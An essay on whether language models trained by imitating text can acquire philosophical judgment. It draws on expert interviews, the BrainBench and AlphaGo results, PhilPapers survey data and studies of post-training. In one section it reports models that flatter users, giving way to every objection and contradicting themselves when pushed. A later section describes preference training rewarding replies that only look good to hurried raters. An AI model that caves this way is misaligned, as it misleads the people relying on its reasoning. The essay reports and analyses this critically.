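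Noichl also makes a sceptical argument in his essay, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In 2024 he informally tried Claude Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and found that they could restate classic arguments and thought experiments fairly well. He pointed out that a system for reproducing and adapting existing text would do the same, so this isn't evidence that the models can do the abstract reasoning that new philosophy requires.

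Noichl gave examples of the models' uneven abilities. They played chess passably but tic-tac-toe very badly. They could explain simulated annealing, a method of searching for good solutions, but could not reliably say which European countries begin with "Q". When OpenAI's o1-preview came out a few weeks later, he used it to check the essay for typing errors, and its response pointed out that there are no such countries. Noichl recorded this in a footnote and kept his conclusion. The tic-tac-toe example probably doesn't hold for current models either, and models have improved so much at mathematics and abstract puzzles that his general doubts about their reasoning need new evidence.

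His more specific observations would be worth repeating. The models struggled to apply a familiar form of argument to a subject where the literature doesn't usually use it, and they became inconsistent in long arguments. When he had several of them debate one another, they repeated commonplaces. These failures are more relevant to philosophy than tic-tac-toe is, and we would expect them from a model that could only reproduce known arguments.

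His point about classic arguments does not depend on which models he tried. If someone asks for objections to utilitarianism and the model replies that the theory could justify framing an innocent person, the answer may come from weighing the theory or from having read that objection thousands of times. Both explanations predict the same reply, so a good answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of judgment, though it isn't evidence that judgment is absent.

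The interviews, also from 2024, were with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American universities. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None believed that the models of the time could reliably help with the thinking that matters in philosophy. Several found them neutral and detached, and reported that it was easy to talk a model into contradicting itself within one session. One said that models apologised profusely without seeming to appreciate their mistakes. Others found them incurious because they answered questions but never asked any.

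A model that gives way to every objection fits the sceptics' view well, since it has learned how an open-minded person talks but not when such a person would concede. But imitating philosophers probably didn't cause this, because many philosophers in the literature refuse to concede. The servility more plausibly comes from the later training that turned the base model into an assistant. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, another post by Dai, suggests that such training can also suppress or distort philosophical reasoning. The interviews were about finished products, so they can't show what pretraining had taught the models.

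Kelly Truelove had ChatGPT read a blog post about an AI research tool for philosophers and predict the comments. According to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* (2026), the prediction did not match the real comments. This was a single attempt, and it concerned opinions about a tool rather than objections to an argument, but it suggests that models may still have something to learn even about how philosophers respond.

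### When weak philosophy reads well

Dai worries that a model that writes like a philosopher but has too little judgment could do more harm than one that is bad at both. He argues that if AI systems are better at producing plausible arguments and persuading people of them than at making real progress, they could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, not just relative to science.

A hypothetical example shows how that might happen. Suppose readers accept 90% of good arguments and 10% of weak ones. If they meet equal numbers of each, 90% of the arguments they accept are good. If they meet ten weak arguments for every good one, the figure falls to 47%, even though the readers are just as careful. If the weak arguments are also written well enough that readers accept 30% of them, it falls to 23%. The quality of accepted philosophy therefore depends on the supply of arguments as well as on the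 readers' care.

AI systems could also produce more arguments than anyone can read. If every argument attracts three replies, a single argument leads to 59,049 replies in the tenth round. Someone has to decide which lines of argument are worth following, and Dai points out that this takes a good deal of intuition. He expects many people to be tempted to let the AI systems draw the conclusions too.

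Readers can also rely less on style as evidence of judgment. In the past, someone who wrote like a professional philosopher had usually spent years learning to assess arguments. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes Schwitzgebel's view that expert human authorship is better evidence than language model authorship that a text's ideas deserve attention. For this reason he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy, and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. His argument allows for models having some judgment, and requires only that their authorship be a less reliable sign of it.

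In early 2024 Dai took some comfort that hardly anyone trusted AI systems to do philosophy. He feared that if the systems seemed to improve more than they had, people would begin to trust them and be hard to dissuade. He has since acknowledged a reason for optimism too. AI systems might speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists often have to wait for experimental results and philosophers usually don't.

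### Philosophical ability as a by-product

In a July 2026 guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog replies to the sceptics that humans developed their ability to do philosophy without anyone training them for it. Answering Newcomb's problem correctly did not lead people to have more children. Natural selection favoured general intelligence and a set of intuitions that helped people survive and reproduce, and philosophical ability came with them. Training that doesn't reward true philosophical beliefs might therefore produce some anyway, and developers, unlike natural selection, can deliberately aim for philosophical competence.

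The post gives examples of knowledge that nobody can check directly. People know that stars continue to exist after moving too far away for their light ever to reach us, and philosophers plausibly know that the best outcome isn't always the one with the highest average welfare. Someone might explain moral knowledge by saying that moral facts depend on human attitudes, which humans can naturally access. The author replies that human attitudes don't determine whether God exists or whether the present moment is special, yet people who claim to know the answers are not obviously all mistaken.

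If humans have some philosophical knowledge, the analogy shows that direct training on philosophical truth isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that imitating text is enough. Our ancestors could die from reasoning badly about a river or a rival. Pretraining, by contrast, penalises a model for failing to predict what someone wrote, even if the writer was wrong. If philosophical ability grew out of reasoning that events repeatedly corrected, a model trained by imitation has copied the results of that process without going through it.

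Copying the results of human judgment may still be valuable. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a thinker who starts with bad intuitions would end up consistently wrong. A model trained on human writing at least starts with something like human intuitions. For example, current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad, even if they have never felt any. A sceptic can reply that the models may only have learned that people call it bad, which would give them a position without the judgment behind it.

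The post ranks current models' answers to philosophical questions below those of PhD students and above those of most undergraduates. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement, and much of what separates a strong undergraduate essay from a weak one is clear writing and knowledge of the standard objections. The author sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems able to discover the right answers to important moral questions. That estimate covers any method of building them, including Carl Shulman's proposal to select ways of reasoning by their success on checkable questions, so it isn't an estimate of what imitation alone can do.

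### Whether philosophy needs a method of its own

Dai's pessimism depends partly on philosophy being unlike other subjects, which the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson denies. Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. He thinks its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. Philosophers, like physicists, can prefer a theory because it is simple and explains a lot.

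If Williamson is right, a model gets relevant practice whenever it is trained on text in which someone weighs rival explanations, such as a scientific review, a court judgment or a discussion of why a program crashed. The small share of philosophy in training text would then matter much less.

Defenders of Dai's view can ask for philosophy's counterpart to Solomonoff induction, but people can evidently practise a method that nobody has made explicit, and a model can learn one by imitation. Scientists weighed theories successfully for centuries before Ray Solomonoff described his ideal in the 1960s. Language models learned to write grammatical English although linguists have never written down all its rules.

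But grammar also differs from philosophy in that fluent speakers notice most grammatical mistakes immediately, so developers could easily tell when models had learned to avoid them. The ability to recognise success therefore seems a more important remedy than an explicit theory, though Dai says philosophy lacks both. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as when readers of Derek Parfit see that he does it very well. But those readers also know Parfit's reputation, and a new argument from a model would not have one. Another Forethought discussion raises the question of whether people could even tell that an AI system had become superhuman at philosophy.

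Williamson's view doesn't remove this difficulty. Even if a physicist and a moral philosopher weigh theories in the same way, a false theory of electricity will eventually produce a machine that doesn't work, while a false theory of duty may never produce anything its supporters would count as a failure. Mathematicians don't rely on experiments either, but they can check their claims with proofs.

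Wittgenstein thought the task of philosophy is to clear up confusions that arise from language, not to construct theories. A philosopher of this kind might show that two people arguing about whether we are free mean different things by "free". Models get a lot of practice at similar work because people constantly ask them to clarify paragraphs and point out ambiguities. The confused person can also say whether the explanation helped, although a fluent explanation may make someone feel less confused without being correct.

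The philosophers interviewed in 2024 complained that the models of the time were abstract and imprecise. Philosophers value precision because a small change of wording can alter what a claim means, and Wittgenstein thought noticing such differences was a large part of what philosophers should do. On his conception of philosophy, the complaint counts more heavily against those models than any failure to solve the problem of free will.

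## Imitating experts with and without an outcome to check against

In chess, Black can defend an attacked king's pawn on the second move by advancing the pawn in front of the king's bishop. This usually loses, because White can sacrifice a knight for an overwhelming attack. The defence is named after Pedro Damiano, a Portuguese player who condemned it in a book of 1512, and strong players now almost never use it. In the chess writing used to train a language model, the move will appear mainly as a mistake. The model doesn't need to find the refutation, because players already gave up the move in serious games after losing with it.

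Programmers similarly repair or delete faulty code, and on help sites the broken version usually appears next to its correction. Scientists drop predictions that fail. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit caused an oddity in Mercury's motion. Observers never confirmed the planet, and astronomers stopped looking after Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity explained the oddity without it.

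Pretraining gives a model no outcome signals, meaning evidence from outside the text about whether an answer was right. But in these fields, such signals have already shaped the text for years, so a model that only imitates the text still benefits from them.

### How a written record loses its mistakes

Small differences in how long people keep ideas can have large effects. Suppose that in each generation authors go on using a proportion s(k) of the ideas of kind *k*. After *t* generations the share of that kind is

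pₜ(k) ∝ p₀(k) s(k)ᵗ

If sound and unsound openings are equally common at first, and each generation of players keeps 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, the unsound ones make up 24% of openings after ten generations and 3% after thirty.

Philosophers also keep some ideas and drop others, but they keep the ones that persuade them. In the late nineteenth century, idealism (roughly, the view that reality is mental or depends on minds) dominated British philosophy. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 4.3% of philosophers favoured idealism about the external world. Historians still disagree about how much of its decline came from good arguments against it and how much from a change of taste.

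Hiring also affects what gets written, because people with academic jobs write more. Imagine two schools of thought with a hundred new PhDs each, equally good at philosophy. Departments hire thirty from the first and ten from the second. If everyone with a job writes forty papers over a career and everyone else writes two, the first school produces about 70% of the papers. A model that imitates those papers will reflect the departments' preferences, whether or not those preferences were justified.

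The philosophical record may still be filtered. If good arguments are slightly more persuasive than bad ones, so that philosophers keep 90% of the good and 85% of the bad in each generation, then bad arguments fall from half of the total to 15% in thirty generations. But this happens only if good arguments keep their advantage. If fashion favours good arguments for fifteen generations and bad ones for the next fifteen, by equal margins, the two kinds end up level again. Chess has a more consistent filter, because a lost game counts against an opening in any period.

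Outcomes can distort a record too. Many failed experiments never appear in print because journals tend to prefer experiments that found an effect. The filtering of chess openings is unusually reliable because a loss is public and both players agree that it happened.

### Copying moves and winning games

In the board game Go, a program that started by copying experts became stronger by also learning from the results of its games. The company DeepMind described this program, AlphaGo, in 2016. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games by strong human players until it predicted the next human move correctly 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favour the moves it had made in games it won. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games.

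Imitation was still useful in the full program, which used a network to suggest moves and then examined them several turns ahead. The program played better with suggestions from the imitator than with those from the improved network. DeepMind attributed this to people choosing a variety of promising moves, whereas training on wins had concentrated the other network on a single best one. A model that has learned the favourite arguments of every philosophical school might be a good source of suggestions for the same reason. However, AlphaGo could also estimate who was winning after each suggested move, and philosophers have no comparable way to evaluate an argument.

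A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, starting with random moves and improving only by playing itself. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. The imitating network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

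So a program can get worse at predicting experts because it has become better than they are. Go players could recognise this because AlphaGo Zero won its hundred games. If a language model began to disagree with nearly every philosopher about free will, its view might be better than theirs, or its training might have gone wrong. Philosophers couldn't tell which from the amount of disagreement, and they have no equivalent of those games to check against.

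### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientific papers are closer to philosophy than Go is, since they consist of prose and their authors often disagree. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitating such papers helps a model predict new results. Their benchmark, BrainBench, uses abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each abstract to report a substantially different result while keeping it coherent. The test is to pick the original.

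Human participants chose between the versions directly. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy penalty, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For example, an average penalty of 2.0 per token gives a perplexity of 7.4, and 2.1 gives 8.2. The test therefore used the same quantity that pretraining minimises, and no model had to explain its choice.

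The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who passed checks on their expertise and attention. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% for self-reported expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, and training one model further on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022 improved its score.

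Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before publication. They also did much worse when given only the results sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods. But neuroscientists write the whole abstract after they know the result, so the opening sentences may contain hints about it. A stricter test would use plans written before the experiment. Repeating the test with current models would also require newer abstracts, because those models may have been trained on the 2023 ones.

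Individual experts are also easier to beat than a group. If eleven neuroscientists were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 82% of the time, about the same as the models. Real experts would gain less, because most of them would get some of the same questions wrong. So pooling many researchers' knowledge could explain much of the models' advantage, even if the models had no insight that the field as a whole lacked. Models and humans did differ in which items they found hard. The correlation between a model's item difficulties and the humans' averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models.

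A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), suggests that the skill doesn't depend on reading as people do. It trained models on scientific text written backwards, and they still excelled at BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the text follows the structure of human language. If so, what a model gains from a body of writing depends heavily on which patterns it contains. In neuroscience, thousands of earlier papers report how brains and animals behaved, so patterns in the papers often hold in the world too.

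Someone could build the same test from philosophy journals by reversing the conclusions of published abstracts. A model that chose the originals would show that it can predict what philosophers conclude from a given starting point. But the correct answer would record only what the author believed, whereas in BrainBench it records what happened in a laboratory, allowing for errors and flukes.

### When practice makes people skilled

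Human experts also differ in how much their practice teaches them. Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying the successful intuitions of firefighters. When they explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed. They argue that intuition becomes skilled if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what happens next, and people have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

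Nurses caring for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them closely found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An early twentieth-century physician had much worse feedback. He often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

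Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and court judges. Philosophers were on neither list. Their work is partly like that of mathematicians, who check whether one claim follows from others, and partly like that of court judges, who weigh considerations on both sides and seldom learn whether they were right.

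Philosophers often get a great deal of feedback from referees and colleagues. Researchers who study experts at work also rely mostly on colleagues' opinions to identify who is good, but Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that those opinions reflect objective success. A fire captain's colleagues have seen how far the fires spread, while a philosopher's colleagues have only read the same papers and formed their own views of them. If they share the philosopher's mistake, their feedback will reinforce it, as the typhoid physician's did.

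Imitation can improve on human judgment even when the imitator receives no feedback, and psychologists knew this decades before language models. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions, giving a weight to each of the test's eleven scales. He didn't use the correct diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet on new cases they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. A formula applies the same weights every time, which removes the day-to-day variation in how a person judges the same case.

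A model trained on philosophers' judgments could gain in the same way. A referee who accepts a form of argument one week and rejects it the next makes some errors that a consistent imitator would avoid. But consistency only helps if the referee's usual reasons are good. A formula fitted to someone who overrates fashionable topics would overrate them every time. Goldberg could tell that his formulas were better than the clinicians because he had independent diagnoses for all 861 patients.

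### Do philosophers make independent mistakes?

An imitator can be more accurate than any of the experts it imitates if it gives their most common answer and their errors are independent. Philosophers' errors may not be independent, because they study many of the same books, often under the same teachers. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 69% of the respondents who gave the region of their doctorate had earned it in the United States.

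Bourget and Chalmers, who organised the survey, report in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) that background only weakly predicted views. American nationality and an American doctorate had the strongest links on average, with an average correlation with philosophical positions of 0.091, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation. A correlation can only reveal influences that differ between respondents, so this result doesn't show that philosophers think independently. If almost everyone has read Hume and Kant, any mistake they all take from that reading won't appear as a difference between groups.

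Personality is less of a threat to independence. Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* found links between personality and philosophical views among laypeople and philosophers, and other researchers have found that extraverted philosophers are more likely to be compatibilists about free will. Such biases push people in different directions, so they partly cancel when many philosophers answer, unless the profession attracts mostly one type of person. Biases from teaching are harder to cancel. Experiments have found that the order in which philosophers meet moral cases can affect which principles they endorse afterwards, so if most courses introduce the cases in the same order, that order will push most students the same way.

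It would help to have philosophers' answers to questions with known answers. Bourget and Chalmers collected some when they asked philosophers to estimate how their colleagues had answered the survey. The table uses the estimates of 216 philosophers from the survey's main target group and leaves out "other" answers.

| View | Average estimate | Actual share | Error of the average | Average error of individuals |
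|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 60.0% | 59.6% | 0.4 points | 15.7 points |
| Physicalism about the mind | 72.4% | 67.6% | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Some statements are true by meaning alone | 50.0% | 70.6% | 20.6 | 23.2 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | 22.0 | 24.4 |

When philosophers estimated other people's opinions on Newcomb's problem, individuals were wrong by almost sixteen points, but their errors cancelled and the average was nearly perfect. On aesthetic value, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, so averaging removed only about a tenth of the error. Philosophers' errors about philosophy itself may be more or less independent than their errors about opinions. But the same profession produced both patterns, and nobody could have told them apart without the survey results. Most philosophical questions have no such results to check answers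 against.

### Do philosophers write most where they are right?

A model can also surpass its sources, even if their errors are not independent, when the people who are better on a question have tended to write more about it. Philosophers write mostly about their specialisms. It is much harder to establish whether specialists are right more often than other philosophers, as Bourget and Chalmers' comparisons of the two groups show. Those comparisons also leave out "other" answers.

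| View | Specialism | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | Philosophy of religion | 20.87% | 86.78% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | Aesthetics | 26.12% | 46.36% |
| Deontology | Normative ethics | 50.07% | 36.08% |
| Two boxes in Newcomb's problem | Decision theory | 70.38% | 59.07% |

Almost four in five philosophers of religion who chose a side were theists, compared with about one in eight of their colleagues. A post on the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) gave two possible explanations soon after the survey. People who already believed in God for other reasons may have gone into philosophy of religion, or the philosophers who have studied the arguments for God most closely may find them convincing.

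If studying philosophy of religion changed nobody's mind, the odds of specialising in it would have to be about 25 times as high for theists as for atheists. That difference is large but not absurd for a subject that many people enter because of their religion. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, suggests that some philosophers of religion may want to make academic philosophy less secular, while others may want to make it secular again. Either motive could attract people who already have firm views.

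Selection is probably at work in aesthetics too, since someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste has less reason to spend a career on it. In decision theory, the gap that selection would have to explain is much smaller. It would appear if two-boxers' odds of specialising in the subject were only about 1.6 times those of one-boxers. The 2009 figure also comes from only 31 decision theorists. According to the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 19 of them chose two boxes, eight chose one, and four gave another answer. With only 27 people choosing either option, a gap of eleven points could easily be due to chance.

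The 2020 survey makes chance a less likely explanation. Another forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one, compared with 39% and 31% of philosophers in general. Its writer still thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". Presumably many atheist philosophers think the same about philosophers of religion. Anyone who wants to defer to specialists in one of these fields but not the other needs a further reason, such as evidence about how people entered each field.

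Selection and expertise could both contribute, and a single survey can't separate them. Researchers could ask students for their views before they choose a specialism and ask again years later. If students who took up decision theory moved towards two boxes more often than equally able students who didn't, selection would not explain the change. Better arguments still might not explain it, because students also learn which views their teachers respect.

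Training a model on the literature raises the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Specialists write most of the professional work on their subjects, so a model that gives more weight to professional writing will lean towards their views. Abreu and colleagues could make their simulated experts write more when they knew more, and could check the model's answers against the facts. Philosophers may also write more about a view because they care about it, whatever they know. Journals also reward surprising theses. Only about one in twenty philosophers in the 2020 survey held that small things never combine to form larger ones, so that strictly speaking there are no tables. Philosophers still discuss the view a great deal, while those who believe in tables mostly feel no need to defend that belief in print.

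### Which parts of philosophy can be checked

The last way to surpass the experts is to combine what different people know. Philosophers often do this, and sometimes they can check the result as strictly as a mathematical proof.

A famous example comes from Derek Parfit's work on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. It starts with ten people at a welfare level of 100. Many philosophers accept that adding ten more people at a level of 20, whose lives are still worth living, doesn't make things worse. Many also accept that it would then be better if all twenty people were at a level of 70, because that is more equal and raises the total from 1,200 to 1,400. If "better than" works like "taller than", twenty people at 70 is a better outcome than ten people at 100. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are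 barely worth living is better than the original ten, which most people find unacceptable.

The four principles might come from four different authors, none of whom noticed that they are inconsistent when taken together. A program could verify the inconsistency once someone had written the principles out precisely. A language model could help by bringing them together. Abreu and colleagues' model was much better at joining facts when it could write down the intermediate step, and philosophers normally write their steps down anyway.

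The proof doesn't show which principle to give up. Of the sixteen ways to accept or reject four principles, the contradiction excludes just one, which is accepting all four. Some philosophers accept the conclusion about the enormous population. Others deny that adding worthwhile lives is always harmless, and a few deny that "better than" is transitive. More such proofs can exclude more combinations, but several consistent positions will probably remain, and choosing between them means weighing what would be lost by giving up each principle.

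Counterexamples are partly checkable. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, so it meets the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Anyone can check that much from the story and the definition.

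The other half of the argument, that Smith doesn't know, is a judgment about the case rather than a deduction, though most philosophers share it. It resembles a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein describe, in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find "sky", but everyone recognises it as correct once they hear it. This kind of recognition gives philosophers real and quick feedback. But a little over a fifth of the philosophers asked in the 2020 survey still endorsed the definition that Gettier attacked.

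Newcomb's problem has checkable parts as well. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000. Taking both boxes also yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed box already contains. A program could confirm both calculations, but it could not determine which of them should guide the choice.

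Philosophers can also test whether an argument for one side damages that side too. Some one-boxers, who think people should choose whichever act is the best evidence of a good result, say their theory must be better because its followers end up rich. Now suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts in the million only for people it expects to leave the thousand behind even when they can see the million. Once people can see the contents, their choice is no longer evidence about them, so these one-boxers would take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this, and they would usually end up as poor as their opponents. If wealth is the test of a theory, theirs fails it in this case. They may have an answer, but philosophers can check the objection by working out what the theory recommends.

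A philosophy paper may contain dozens of steps that readers can check and a final judgment that they can't. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable and much less so at detecting fraud. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, philosophers should become good at spotting invalid inferences and ambiguous words, because colleagues can point out these errors and philosophers can then see them for themselves. They have much less opportunity to learn how well they weigh considerations against one another.

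The same split should appear in what a model gains from imitating philosophers. Philosophers have been correcting invalid steps in the literature for centuries, and a model can learn from those corrections. For the final weighing, it has the verdicts of people who never found out whether they were right. Confident verdicts are not much more reliable than hesitant ones. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together rather than on how good it is, so a philosopher with a tidy but false theory may write confidently.

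## How training after pretraining changes philosophical answers

Almost everyone who asks a language model about free will is using a post-trained model. If it replies with a careful survey of compatibilism and its rivals, that may reflect the philosophical writing it learned to predict or a company's wish for an assistant that sounds fair. To tell what pretraining contributed, we need to know how each later stage of training changes the answer.

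### Imitating chosen answers

When developers train a base model to imitate chosen replies, it learns, as in pretraining, to give each kind of answer about as often as it appears in the training text, but the few people who wrote the replies now determine those proportions. Suppose that a base model, asked whether there are moral facts, argues that there are in 40% of its attempts, argues that there aren't in another 40%, and surveys both sides in the rest. If 95% of the chosen replies to such questions survey both sides, training moves the model towards doing so 95% of the time, even if the replies contain no new argument for suspending judgment.

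Another model may also write the chosen replies, which is called distillation. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay from August 2026, even a model trained without reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the written reasoning of earlier models trained with it. If companies train on text from one another's models, that would help explain why Freeborn found that models from rival companies agree on questions that divide philosophers.

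### Training on what raters prefer

Preference training adjusts the model to produce replies that raters score highly, without moving it too far from its starting point. In the usual mathematical description, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. With β at 0.1, a reply that scores 0.3 points more than an equally likely rival becomes about twenty times as likely as the rival. A mild taste for gentle, balanced answers can therefore become near uniformity. Shi and Haupt saw variety fall in this way even when the preferred answers came from real philosophers.

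Raters reward the replies they like when they read them. A philosopher may reward a good objection, but a rater in a hurry may reward one that only looks good, and the model's training doesn't distinguish between the two objections.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* summarises the evidence that post-training reduces variety. Researchers described the effect in preference-trained models in 2022, and studies that follow a model through its whole training find losses at every stage. The essay cautions that most studies measure variety in words and phrasing, so they can't easily distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. It also notes that some of the lost variety consists of bad answers. For example, a base model's hundred replies might include forty muddled ones and sixty that contain six good arguments between them. A trained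 model that gives a hundred clear replies containing only two of those arguments is more reliable but less useful for finding new ideas.

### Written principles

Some developers write down how they want a model to think. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to generate example text and rank responses. In an earlier form of the method, called constitutional AI, a model receives a rule in ordinary language and judges which of two replies follows it better.

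Anthropic says the document's central ethical aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with skill in practical decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. To shape the model, Anthropic mostly prefers good judgment applied case by case to clear rules. Lawfare reads the result as Aristotelian virtue ethics and notes that Amanda Askell, who led the work, has a doctorate in moral philosophy. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to keep "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and not to adopt a fixed ethical framework.

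This makes Claude's answers on ethics hard to use as evidence about pretraining. If Claude sounds like a virtue ethicist, that could be because virtue ethics has a narrow lead among philosophers or because Claude was trained on a document that describes a virtuous agent. If it declines to choose between Kant and Mill, it may be following that document. The request for calibration is also hard to train for. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can count how many of the moral claims a model considers 70% likely are true, so training can reward the model for sounding suitably unsure but can't check its percentages.

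Companies' choices at this stage may also explain why Claude and Grok behave so differently in ethical dilemmas after learning from much the same public text. The Decoder describes a market in which ethical stances work like product features.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would seem to offer philosophy more, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A model attempts a mathematical problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at those it could already sometimes solve.

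Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second answer. They gave openly available models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k for *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

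which rises quickly even when q is small. Suppose that a base model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at easier problems and 2% at harder ones. After RLVR, it succeeds on 60% of attempts at the easier problems and never on the harder ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the results would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
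| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate for first attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

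A model given many attempts might reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had correctly answered 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have produced them, though this comparison used only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. By contrast, a model distilled to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

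*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives one reason why standard RLVR may stay within the base model's range. The model learns from successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If it makes eight attempts per problem, as in some of Yue and colleagues' experiments, it will fail all eight 43% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 92% of the time when each has a 1% chance. The paper argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can overcome this barrier.

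Other groups also dispute the finding. They report that longer RLVR, with better controls on how the model changes, lets it solve problems the base model could not. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would have this effect. They tested methods current in early 2025 on models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* accepts that RLVR narrows a model's search but points out that it has also produced most of the recent progress in mathematics and code.

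Nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects where a program can identify the successful attempts. In philosophy, a base model that produces a brilliant objection once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone finds it, and a philosopher who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 43 hours to review them all. A model that produced a good objection one time in three would be more useful, even if it lost some range. But RLVR can't directly train a model to do this in philosophy, because no program can identify the good objections.

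### The case for an earlier checkpoint

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes that an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, may be better at philosophy than the finished model, and that companies should develop such a version for research.

One reason the essay gives is the narrowing of ideas. A model that begins a piece of writing in a familiar way tends to reach a familiar conclusion. Style is another concern, because recent models compress their sentences and use jargon that seems precise but isn't. The essay treats this as its least serious concern, since formulaic prose can still contain sound reasoning.

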